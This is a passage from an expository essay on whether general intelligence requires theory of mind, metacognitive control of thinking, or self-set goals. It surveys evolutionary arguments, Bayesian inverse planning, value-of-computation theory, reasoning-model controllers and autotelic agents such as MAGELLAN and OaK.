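Agüera y Arcas (2025) next argues that other minds are the hardest things to predict. Unlike a rock, another person watches you and responds, so what you do changes what she does, which changes what you do next. Animals that live together gain from predicting one another, but an animal that gets better at this also becomes harder for the others to predict. The result is Humphrey's ratchet again. Agüera y Arcas guesses that cooperation contributed more than rivalry, because evolution favours successful groups as well as individuals. People who can model one another can also divide up work and knowledge. He illustrated this to an audience by saying that no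 individual human can go to the moon (Harvard Gazette, *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*).

The book's central chapter, Antikythera's *Other Minds*, goes as far as claiming that "theory of mind is mind". It credits theory of mind with language, purposeful decisions, free will and consciousness. The link that matters for general intelligence is between theory of mind and reasoning about situations that aren't real. To know that your flatmate wrongly thinks her keys are in the drawer, you have to represent them as being there while remembering that they aren't. People also reason about unreal situations when they plan a journey or ask what would have happened if they had taken the other job. If the social use came first, it could have made the others possible. But animals may instead have first imagined alternatives to find food, and later used the ability on each other.

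In this theory, self-awareness is the same modelling applied to oneself. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, takes this idea from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. People observe very little of what happens in their own brains, so they need a simplified model of themselves, much as they need one of anybody else. They use it when they ask, for example, whether they would enjoy a job in another city. Agüera y Arcas describes this thinking as a dialogue in which an inner storyteller proposes ideas and an inner critic responds on behalf of the person's future self.

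If he is right, a system that gets good at modelling others should get much of its metacognition with little extra training, though it would still need feedback on its own answers.

Agüera y Arcas partly agrees with the researchers who favour scaling. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contains no magic ingredient and that progress so far "really has been just a scale game". He accepts the argument from prediction, so he does not call for a theory-of-mind module. But he also said that making transformers bigger would not solve everything. Longer context windows, for example, had not provided long-term memory. He is most interested in what he calls social scaling, in which many models work together.

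### Octopuses, spiders and a theory that stretches

Octopuses are hard to explain with any theory that traces intelligence to social life. They learn throughout their lives, hunt flexibly and escape from aquarium tanks, yet they mostly live alone, meet mainly to mate and sometimes eat each other. They also die too early to raise their young, so they can't pass on what they know.

Agüera y Arcas offers several replies in the *Other Minds* chapter. An octopus has no armour and eats many kinds of animal, so it has to predict predators and prey, which have minds of their own. Its ancestors may have been more sociable than it is. And about three fifths of its neurons are in its arms, which can act without the central brain and exchange only limited information, so perhaps the arms had to model one another, as the members of a rowing crew do. He admits that this last suggestion sounds absurd but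 finds it plausible.

The reply about predators and prey is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Humphrey and Dunbar were talking about life in groups of one's own species, and it now appears that having predators and prey can be enough. The reply about the arms defends the theory by defining theory of mind too broadly. If an arm that anticipates another arm is modelling a mind, so is almost any part of a complicated system that adjusts to another part. Agüera y Arcas does suggest that small pieces of the human cortex model each other too. Under that definition, intelligence requires theory of mind because almost everything counts as theory of mind.

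*Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre long, hunts other spiders by plucking their webs to imitate a trapped insect. It learns by trial and error which signals work on which species, and it can take detours of up to an hour during which it loses sight of its prey. Agüera y Arcas counts the deception as theory of mind, although he allows in a note that the spider may be competent without comprehension. It could deceive its prey without representing any belief if it had only learned which rhythm brings which species closer. If a brain as small as *Portia*'s can model other minds, the growth of primate brains needs some further explanation, such as the number of individuals to track or the depth of the reasoning.

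### How to infer a mind from behaviour

Working out what someone wants from what she does is a problem in probability. Suppose a woman is walking towards a junction, and you think she is equally likely to be going to a café or to the station. People heading for the café turn left with probability 0.8, while people heading for the station turn left with probability 0.3. She turns left. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that the goal gave to the action, then divides by the total:

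P(café | left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If she comes to a second junction with the same odds and turns left again, the probability of the café rises to about 0.88.

The values 0.8 and 0.3 come from imagining what a fairly sensible person would do if she wanted coffee, allowing for mistakes and indirect routes. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning because a planner goes from goals to actions and the observer works backwards.

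Beliefs come in when the same goal can lead to different actions. Suppose the café moved last week to the street on the right, and half of its customers have heard. Those who haven't heard still turn left with probability 0.8, while those who have do so with probability 0.1. The observer now needs three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of turning left | Probability after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
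| Café, hasn't heard about the move | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Café, has heard | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Station | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The café is still her more likely destination, at 0.6, but nearly all of that probability is for the case where she is wrong about where it is. From her single left turn, you have learned something about both what she wants and what she wrongly believes, and you might reasonably call out that the café has moved.

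The calculation grows quickly when she is also thinking about you. Suppose she wants to avoid you and knows you are waiting on one of the two streets. To predict her turn, you need to know where she thinks you are, which depends on what she thinks you expect her to do. Each layer of this reasoning has to be repeated for every hypothesis in the layer above. With ten hypotheses per layer, one layer takes 10 calculations, two take 100 and five take 100,000. The repaired agents of Meulemans and colleagues can think through any number of layers only because they have unlimited computation. Real reasoners presumably drop unlikely hypotheses, reuse old conclusions and stop early.

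Agüera y Arcas cites Dunbar's estimates that monkeys manage one layer and other apes two. Neanderthals may have managed four, which is towards the low end for modern adults, but the Neanderthal figure is an extrapolation.

The number of people matters as well as the depth. If you have twenty classmates, you have twenty relationships to track. Each classmate also has a relationship with you and with the other nineteen, which adds 20 × 20 = 400 more, and their thoughts about those relationships number in the thousands. Keeping track of all this could certainly take a lot of brain capacity, whether brains grew to do it or to find fruit.

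Acting at random is a simple way out of the regress, and it limits how much modelling the arms race can require. A startled cockroach picks more or less at random among a few escape directions, and no predator can outguess a random choice by thinking harder. Likewise, if the woman at the junction flips a fair coin, your fifth layer of reasoning predicts her choice no better than your first. Deeper modelling helps only when the other party is partly predictable, and it helps most reliably when they want you to understand them, as a teacher or a colleague does.

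### Learners that set each other problems

A learner alone in a fixed world eventually runs out of new problems to solve. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that groups of learners can avoid this, because each agent's progress changes the task the others face. They call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, since no teacher designs it.

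When one competitor finds a winning strategy, the other starts losing and so has a reason to find a counter-strategy, which the first must then overcome. AlphaZero learned in much this way by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was.

Cooperation generates problems differently. Suppose several agents fish in the same lake and each gets a reward for its own catch. As they get better at fishing, they begin to empty the lake, so it becomes worth learning to hold back. Once most of them do, an agent that keeps overfishing can do very well, so the others have to learn to spot it and respond. Each solution makes the next problem possible, without anyone having to design it.

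However, rivals can keep posing each other new problems without the problems getting harder. They can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. Leibo and colleagues discuss this danger. An agent that forgets its old strategies could keep rediscovering them for ever.

A system can also learn from rivals, and even reach superhuman skill, without representing anyone's beliefs. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, did not try to model its opponent's psychology. Agüera y Arcas explains that the best move in Go depends on the board and the rules, and that assuming a perfect opponent is safer than guessing at a flawed one. Poker, diplomacy and office life are different because people in them hide information and want different things. But the Go example shows that social pressure and theory of mind are separate,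 though the evolutionary argument often treats them as one.

Evans and colleagues expect the next large advance to come from this kind of interaction. They think the idea that a single machine will improve itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each earlier leap created a new social unit of thought. Primate groups, language, and then writing and bureaucracy all let a collective know more than its members. The Sumerian accounting system worked even though a scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what it did for the economy.

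They think AI will continue the sequence. An agent with a difficult task could make copies of itself, give them different parts of the work and combine the results, and a copy that got stuck could assemble a team of its own. They also find a small-scale version of this inside single models, whose written reasoning can resemble a debate among several people. They therefore argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles, rules and checks on power, as into the agents themselves. Their model is a courtroom, where the roles of judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them.

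The essay is short and argues largely by analogy. It treats as settled that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, which the diet findings dispute. Another problem is that copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Agüera y Arcas himself argues that a partner whose every move you can predict adds nothing to a team, because you could have done its part yourself. Copies can save time by working in parallel, but they would need different information, experience or training to be wiser together than apart. Evans and colleagues do say that copies should differentiate, but they leave open how far a change of role is enough.

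### When social and general ability come apart

People provide a more direct test than octopuses. If intelligence consisted of modelling minds, someone who found that difficult should find everything difficult. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave children a test with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children answer correctly by about the age of four. Of 20 autistic children, 16 answered wrongly, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome answered correctly, although their average mental age was lower. So difficulty with other people's beliefs did not follow general ability.

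A defender can fairly reply that failing one question about a doll doesn't show that someone has no model of other people, and that many autistic people pass such tests, especially when they are older. Everyone in the experiment had also grown up with language and customs that earlier people with theory of mind had built. The evidence is therefore consistent with theory of mind having been essential to the history of human intelligence. But it counts against the claim that each intelligent individual must be good at it, which would have to be true for theory of mind to be part of what general intelligence means.

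It is still sensible to include theory of mind in the definition of general intelligence, because many of the tasks people care about involve other people. A system that was hopeless at negotiation and teaching would not be fully general. But this only justifies counting theory of mind as one ability alongside mathematics and memory, without showing that the other abilities come from it.

The social argument is stronger as a claim about what performance requires than as a claim about how intelligence evolved. In that form it joins the arguments from prediction and reward, with the further claim that modelling others helps most when interests partly overlap and information is private. The evolutionary history, even if disputed, illustrates how such situations could favour the ability to model other minds.

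Theory of mind evolved without a designer, so the same history doesn't support the idea that someone must design it into AI. Agüera y Arcas thinks ordinary training has already produced it in language models. If anything needs designing, it is the training environment. A developer who accepted the social argument might keep the usual networks and learning methods but use computation to train them among other learners that remember how they were treated, rather than to generate another million programming problems.

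## The case that a mind must monitor and steer its own thinking

Agüera y Arcas expects a system that models other people well to get much of its metacognition from the same ability. Many psychologists and computer scientists focus more on its practical use. Anyone who thinks has limited time and several ways to use it, so it helps to notice when a line of thought isn't making progress and switch to another. On this view, a system could know a great deal and reason well but still perform badly because it worked on the wrong part of a problem or stopped too soon.

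### A level that works and a level that watches

The psychologist John Flavell helped to make metacognition a field of study with a 1979 article on what people know about their own thinking and how they keep track of it. In *Metamemory* (1990), Nelson and Narens proposed a model that researchers still use. The object level does the thinking, such as memorising a French word or searching for a name. The meta level holds a model of that work, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In control, it flows the other way and can start, continue, change or stop the work. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it.

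A mind that controlled its thinking without monitoring it wouldn't know how the work was going, because giving an instruction provides no information about progress. If it could only monitor, it could observe its thinking but not change it.

In this model, a student learning French words first decides how well she needs to know them. After each attempt at a word, she compares her progress with that standard and either tries another technique, such as a rhyme or a mental picture, or moves on.

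This works only as well as her judgement does. Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it in a test. The students recalled 49%, though they studied each item only once, so ordinary revision may go better. Nelson and Narens suspect that people often check whether an item is still in short-term memory, where almost anything they have just read will be. Their early results suggested that people judge more accurately after a short delay. The ease with which a thought comes can also mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, memories that come easily are often correct, but in hurried reasoning ease creates an illusion of being right.

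Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection as an imperfect instrument, like a telescope whose distortions can be studied. Even wrong readings matter because people act on them. For example, a student who wrongly feels ready for a test stops studying. The model defines the two levels by the direction in which information flows between them, not by their location in the brain, so one neural network could in principle play both roles.

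### When no single method is enough

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that AI needs better metacognition. Its eleven authors come from psychology, computer science, engineering and behavioural science, and include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. They argue that AI has become clever without becoming wise, and that wisdom is largely skill in managing one's own ways of thinking.

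Johnson and colleagues write that nobody would need wisdom if life were like a textbook, where every problem has a correct answer and comes with the information needed to find it. But someone deciding whether to leave her job to look after a sick parent has to weigh income against duty, which share no common scale. The experience may change what she wants. She can't list everything that might happen, and nothing in her past closely resembles her situation. Johnson and colleagues add three other difficulties: systems so sensitive that tiny differences ruin a forecast, patterns that change while one is learning them, and calculations too large for any computer.

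People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what caused what, but these object-level strategies often conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both sensible rules, but neither specifies when to prefer the other. In Johnson and colleagues' account, people use metacognition to choose between strategies, to notice and seek out information a strategy lacks, and to check whether the result is plausible before acting on it.

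The example shows that good decisions often depend on choosing between strategies, but it is less clear that the choosing is a separate ability. The cardiologist may have learned from treating many patients that a detailed history is worth more than seniority, in which case her wisdom is just further medical knowledge. An unfamiliar case would distinguish the two explanations. If her skill is general, she should also know when to ask for help with a legal contract or a broken boiler.

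Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a wise AI might not think much like a wise person. Human metacognition has adapted to save scarce mental effort, and a machine with more computation available might reasonably think for much longer before acting. But computation still takes time and energy, and more of it cannot supply information the machine lacks.

### What a thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a calculation. Its roots go back to 1968, when, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, recount, I. J. Good suggested controlling a chess program's search by how much each piece of analysis should improve the move. Russell and Wefald treated every piece of thinking as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. For a single piece of thinking followed by a choice, its value is:

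Value of thinking = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

Suppose option A is worth 10 to you, while option B is worth either 4 or 18, with equal chance. B is worth 11 on average, so if you had to choose now, you would take B. But suppose some thought would tell you B's actual value. Half the time you would find that it is 4 and take A for 10, and half the time you would find that it is 18 and take B. Your expected result is then (10 + 18) / 2 = 14. Thinking first adds 3, so it is worth doing if the time and effort it takes matter less to you than that gain.

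If B could be worth only 4 or 8, you would take A whatever you found out, so thinking about B would gain you nothing. Uncertainty about an option is a reason to think about it only if the result could change your choice.

Real thinking is also sometimes wrong. If your verdict on B is right three times out of four, a favourable verdict makes B worth 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 4 = 14.5 on average, and an unfavourable one makes it worth 7.5, so you take A instead. Your expected result is (14.5 + 10) / 2 = 12.25, so the thinking adds only 1.25, before subtracting anything for the time and effort it takes. If your verdict is right just 55% of the time, even an unfavourable one leaves B worth 10.3, more than A's 10, so you would take B either way and the thinking adds nothing. An agent therefore can't tell whether to think further without some idea of how reliable its thinking is, which monitoring should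 supply.

A thinker following the one-step rule stops when the next step alone would not be worth its penalty, which often means stopping too early. In the example with 55% verdicts, a single verdict can never change your choice, but two unfavourable ones in a row, if their errors are independent, lower B to about 9.6 and make you choose A. The pair is therefore worth a little, although the first alone is worth nothing. Hay and colleagues proved that a thinker following this rule never continues when the ideal policy would stop. They also proved that the ideal policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In the first example, perfect information is worth 3, so if the penalty is 0.5 per step, an ideal thinker takes at most six steps on average.

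Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it has no reason to stop thinking early. Metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason) matters to agents whose computation is limited. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) points out that Deep Blue needed to evaluate 200 million chess positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov, who played nearly as well while evaluating about three a second. The paper takes this as evidence that selective thinking is the essence of intelligence. But Deep Blue won, so a great deal of computation can make up for being bad at choosing what to compute. Cheaper computers make this easier, but the number of positions multiplies with every extra move of lookahead, and most problems outside games have more options at each step than chess does, so even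 a very fast machine has to leave most possibilities unexamined.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the exact value of thinking means comparing every sequence of thoughts that might follow. Ten possible steps at each of six points make a million sequences, and there are more to compare if each step can have different results. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that this calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. An agent that did the full calculation could spend longer choosing how to think about a chess move than thinking about the move.

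The argument also seems to lead to an infinite regress. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could pick an amount straight away, but she might first choose a way of deciding, such as building a spreadsheet or copying a friend. Choosing between those methods also takes thought, so perhaps she should first decide how to choose a method, and so on, with no stopping point given by the argument.

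Some theorists have tried to solve the infinite series of levels all at once by looking for a limit it converges to. Thorstad finds this an implausible description of anyone with limited time. In his view, people face only the first few levels because they cannot act on considerations at higher ones. He treats each level as a separate problem with its own best answer, which at the twelfth level may well be to do nothing.

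Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by changing what is optimised. A designer looks for the program that will do best over its whole life on the machine that has to run it, rather than for the best deliberation before each decision. They call such a program bounded-optimal. It might contain a crude rule, such as "give up after five minutes", and would never have to work out whether the rule was a good one. The designer, or evolution or training, does the work of finding the rule, and that work is spread over every later use. Defenders of scaling make the same point about the huge amount of experience that models need in training.

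Callaway and colleagues showed that a program can learn such shortcuts. The benefit of further thinking usually lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything, which are both much easier to estimate. The program learned by trial and error how much weight to give each of these, and how much to allow for the effort of further thinking. In one test it had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. Its score was never more than 5.19% below that of the ideal policy, and averaged 20% above that of the one-step rule. These were toy problems with known probabilities, but they cite evidence that people also learn from experience which kinds of thinking are worthwhile.

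Human shortcuts are often feelings. A quiz contestant presses the buzzer before she recalls the answer because she feels that she knows it. Nelson and Narens report that people can make fairly accurate judgements of this kind faster than they can recall the answer. Thorstad sees such feelings as an important part of how people choose a method, since responding to a sense of difficulty takes far less work than analysing one's own reasoning.

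Any shortcut will sometimes fail. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that this mistake doesn't show that their metacognition is bad, because the only certain way to avoid such errors would be to check every quick answer, which would waste a lot of effort on those that were right. He adds that people tend to get the problem right when the numbers are different, so the control that failed here may work well in general.

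### Steering as an ordinary skill

The way out of the regress is a problem for anyone who thinks metacognition has to be designed in. If people control their thinking with habits learned from experience, this control looks like an ordinary skill that reinforcement learning should be able to teach. A developer would reward right answers, penalize computation, and let the model learn when to check its work and when to give up.

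Researchers have already added something close to self-monitoring to language models. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a learned controller reads a model's internal states at intervals and decides whether the model should continue or answer. The controller's objective includes a penalty for each token. If the penalty is 0.0001 and a correct answer is worth 1, another 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1, so continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Reasoning models also learn some self-monitoring during their own training. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that these models often reflect on their work and that this is associated with higher accuracy, though researchers disagree about whether it amounts to metacognition.

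Johnson and colleagues doubt that the usual training is enough to teach a model to steer its own thinking. They don't object to a model learning rules of thumb from experience, but they think learning when to use each rule is different. Training usually scores the output and not the reasoning behind it, so a judge can approve an answer that was reached for the wrong reasons. They suggest training a model first to recognise what a situation calls for, such as admitting ignorance, and then to do it well. They concede, however, that scoring outputs may indirectly favour sound strategies. Their complaint is partly that nobody can easily see which strategies a model has learned. That is a good reason to want more transparent models, but a weaker reason to think that models can't learn to steer.

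The more serious worry is that learned habits will fail on unfamiliar problems. A controller learns most about the situations it reaches often. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* notes that a controller gets only weak learning signals from stopping points it rarely reaches, so one that nearly always stops early gets little practice at judging long chains of thought.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were poor at deciding where to direct their effort. The models were given a whole mathematics exam, with one token limit for all the questions, and shown how many points each question carried. A sensible candidate would start with the questions that earn the most points for the least work. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given (the correlation between that order and the order they followed was 0.68) and almost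 ignored the points. As the exam grew from five questions to twenty, the share that the open-weight models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth more points. The tests covered five open-weight models and two from DeepSeek, which were not the strongest of 2026.

A plausible explanation is that models practise mostly on one question at a time, so they learn to think hard about whichever question they are given. A defender of ordinary training would train them on whole exams, and Fan and colleagues mention a method that already trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, although in a fixed order. A sceptic would expect models trained this way to have the same trouble with the next unfamiliar arrangement. Testing whether practice at rationing effort in some settings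 carries over to very different ones would settle the matter.

The formal theory can't handle some unfamiliar problems either. Calculating the value of thinking about option B required knowing that it was worth either 4 or 18. If B could also have ruined you, thinking about 4 and 18 would not have revealed it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) makes this point about earlier research, in which computation improves the output of a fixed model. Sometimes a learner has to stop refining its existing ideas and look for new ones. The paper describes a 2012 model called PROBE, which keeps its current strategy, switches to another it has been tracking, or creates a new one. It uses a fixed threshold to decide when to create one. A threshold is a very simple piece of metacognition, and there is no obvious reason why training couldn't produce one. It is much harder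 for a designer or a training algorithm to choose a threshold that works well in situations nobody has met.

Steering might work better when a separate component does it. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues that training a model to reason and to regulate its reasoning at the same time entangles the two and may disturb the reasoning. At Meta, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a separate controller in *Thinking Before Thinking*. Worker models attempted the task while the controller worked in cycles. In each cycle it updated a short account of progress, proposed next steps, judged which was worth the computation, and instructed the workers. In a proof, for example, it might identify an unchecked step that the rest depended on and assign workers to that step alone. The comparison agent had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, but chose each action in a single call after reading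 the accumulated history.

The separate controller scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Averaged over three leading models, scores rose by 3.6 to 4.2 points on tests of abstract reasoning, long chains of reasoning and mathematical proof. When GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct computer programs, its programs passed 71.5% of tests, up from 63.7%. This is good evidence that a separate meta level can help on long tasks, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the shorter record or from the separate stages.

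Dahal and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence that general intelligence requires a new kind of mechanism. They gave an existing language model instructions, tools and organised notes, and it could already judge progress well enough to use them without being trained as a special controller. The engineers designed the division of labour, but the model's ability to do the controller's job came from ordinary training. The division also did not always help. The controller's own calls counted towards the limit, so when the limit was small, thinking about what to do next could do more harm than good.

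## The case that an agent must set its own goals

The controllers that Dahal and colleagues tested could decide how to work on a proof, but people had already decided that the proof was worth attempting. Some researchers think this reliance on people is the main limit on today's AI, because a system that works only on problems people give it will stop learning when those problems run out. Others think a highly intelligent system needs no goals of its own, and that everyone would be safer if it had none.

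People who say that an agent must set its own goals often mean different things by it. Suppose a chemist's employer asks her to improve a battery. She plans to test the electrodes first and then the electrolyte, which is breaking a given goal into steps. Nobody has told her what counts as an improvement, so she infers from what the company's customers need that the battery should be cheaper rather than lighter. This is inferring an unstated goal. She also notices that her electron microscopy is getting better every week and keeps practising it, though she has no use for it yet, which is choosing what to learn next. A year later she decides that batteries don't matter enough to her and leaves to restore church organs, which is choosing an ultimate end.

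Coding agents already break given goals into steps. Games without instructions, such as ARC-AGI-3 and the 70 miniature worlds of DiG-bench, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 469*, test whether a system can infer what nobody has stated. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most arguments for self-set goals are about choosing what to learn next, while most arguments against them are about ultimate ends.

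### Choosing what to practise

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take children as their model. Children invent their own problems and judge for themselves whether they have succeeded. An artificial agent that does the same is autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They distinguish such agents, which choose what to learn next, from systems that break a given goal into steps, with one part setting sub-goals for another to earn an external reward. Co-author Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, of the French research institute Inria, has been developing the idea since the 2000s.

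In their framework, a goal consists of a description and a measure of success. The goal "put the cylinder in the drawer" might come with a function that returns 1 when the cylinder is in the drawer and 0 when it isn't. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies both. The most advanced autotelic agents learn to produce both and can therefore reward themselves.

The agent learns in a loop. It looks at its situation and generates a goal, then acts for a while, scores the attempt and adjusts its behaviour to score better next time. It can also learn from failure. If it drops the cylinder on the floor, it can learn from the attempt as if putting the cylinder there had been the goal. Finally, it updates its estimates of how good it is at each goal and uses them to choose its next goal.

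That choice matters because an agent in a large world could spend its whole life on goals that teach it nothing. Oudeyer's answer is to choose by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate:

Learning progress = | success rate now − success rate earlier |

Suppose an agent has three goals and practises each in proportion to its learning progress:

| Goal | Success earlier | Success now | Learning progress | Share of practice |
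|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Walk through a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 97% |

The agent spends nearly all its time stacking cups because that is the only goal on which it is making much progress. As it nears mastery, its progress slows and it moves on.

An agent that favours goals of medium difficulty would often choose the same goals as one that follows learning progress. But it would keep trying to guess coin tosses, because it would always succeed about half the time. An agent that follows learning progress would give up, because its success rate would not change. Learning progress counts falls in success as well as rises, so if the agent's success rate at picking up cups fell from 0.99 to 0.70, it would go back and practise.

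Learning progress measures only past improvement, so it can't distinguish a goal that will become possible next month from one that never will. An agent that can't yet catch one ball makes no progress at juggling three, just as it makes none at walking through a wall. The agent therefore has to try some goals at random. If one attempt in five is random, the agent in the example chooses to stack cups 84% of the time and to walk into the wall 7% of the time.

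Whether an agent chooses its own goals also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even from a list that engineers wrote. One of their examples is Agent57, a program that adjusts the balance between outside rewards and curiosity before each training episode. Its designers treated the mechanism that makes this adjustment as separate from the agent. If you count it as part of the agent, as Colas and colleagues suggest, the same program sets its own goals, although what it learns has not changed.

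Inventing goals is harder than selecting them. Most agents in the survey can only choose goals that resemble those they have already encountered. IMAGINE is an exception. It recombines phrases it has learned into new goals, which improved both its exploration and its ability to generalise.

### A language model that predicts its own progress

An agent with three goals can count its successes at each one, but with 25,000 goals, testing each ten times would take 250,000 attempts, and the results would soon be out of date. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), including Oudeyer and Colas, reduced the testing needed by training a language model to predict its own success rate.

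The model had 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and acted in a text world called Little-Zoo. It could pick up objects and combine them to grow plants, plant-eating animals and meat-eating animals. Each goal paired an instruction with a particular set of objects, and some goals were impossible. For example, the agent couldn't "grow a lion" in a scene without water, because it needed water to grow plants and plants to grow animals.

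Little-Zoo has about 20 million such pairs. For the main training experiment, the researchers sampled 25,000 in the same proportions as the whole. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent that chose uniformly would spend about 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts on impossible goals and only about 500 on carnivores.

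Gaven and colleagues trained two versions of the same language model. One acted, and the other read a goal and estimated the probability that the first would achieve it. The estimator learned from the agent's recent successes and failures. They also saved older versions of the estimator, so they could calculate learning progress as the difference between an old estimate and the current one. A language model represents similar goals in similar ways, so when the agent succeeds at growing one plant, the estimates for other plants can rise too.

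The researchers compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating progress. The most thorough method regularly paused training to test every goal, which took too much computation to be practical. Another needed much less computation and recorded results separately for each goal that the agent practised. The other two used groups of similar goals that the researchers had drawn up, with all the impossible goals in a group of their own. One tested samples from each group, and the other recorded each group's results during practice.

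Without ready-made groups, only MAGELLAN led the agent to at least 90% success in every category, while recording each goal separately and choosing goals uniformly did not. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. The average error with separate records was 0.53, because that method predicted failure on every new goal. This prediction was exactly right for carnivores, but only because agents trained with separate records never learned to grow them.

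Ready-made groups still worked better in some ways. Their average error was 0.09, and the agent learned faster with them because it could dismiss all the impossible goals together. They also helped when the agent had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on the rest. With no learning progress to guide it, the agent had to search at random, and the groups shortened the search. But when the researchers replaced every goal with a new one while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN transferred its estimates to the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the groups.

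MAGELLAN is the clearest working example of goal setting through metacognition, because the agent chooses what to practise by monitoring its own ability. But the agent selected goals from a list, and the Little-Zoo environment checked whether it had succeeded. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent must choose its own goals. A developer could use the same estimator to decide which programming problems a model should practise next, and the model would learn the same things in the same order without setting any goals.

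### An agent that creates its own subproblems

Sutton wants an agent that doesn't need a list. His design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about where its options lead. A summary of his talk from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) lists five steps.

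Suppose the agent is a baby who hears a rattle. The baby first creates a new feature, a way of recognising the sound. It then sets itself the subproblem of making the sound happen again, and learns to solve it by grasping the toy and shaking it. This solution is a new option. Next, the baby learns a model of what the option leads to, perhaps that shaking the toy makes a parent look round. Finally, it plans with the model, for instance by shaking the toy when it wants attention. New options bring the agent into new situations, where it can find more features.

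Sutton used a video of a baby moving from toy to toy to make this point in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. "We have to create our own sub-problems," he said, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In his design, the agent breaks a goal into steps and chooses what to learn next, but it does this in pursuit of a reward and doesn't choose its ultimate ends. This fits his earlier view, with Silver and colleagues, that one reward can be enough. OaK adds built-in machinery for inventing subproblems, a kind of discovery method that "The Bitter Lesson" allows.

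Nobody has yet shown that OaK works at a large scale. Sutton acknowledged this at MIT and said the main reason was the lack of reliable continual learning, since neural networks that keep learning tend to forget or to lose their ability to learn. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options* (2026) describes a system that combines skills with a learned model of what they achieve. To master a target skill, the system practises component skills and uses the model to find those it can complete reliably. An agent of this kind might learn to pick things up and pour drinks in order to make coffee. This is evidence that skills and a model of them can work together, but not that an agent can decide for itself what is worth learning.

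BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed called synthetic data, which models or simulators generate for training, "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no developer can prepare every useful task in advance, and an agent will sometimes have to set its own.

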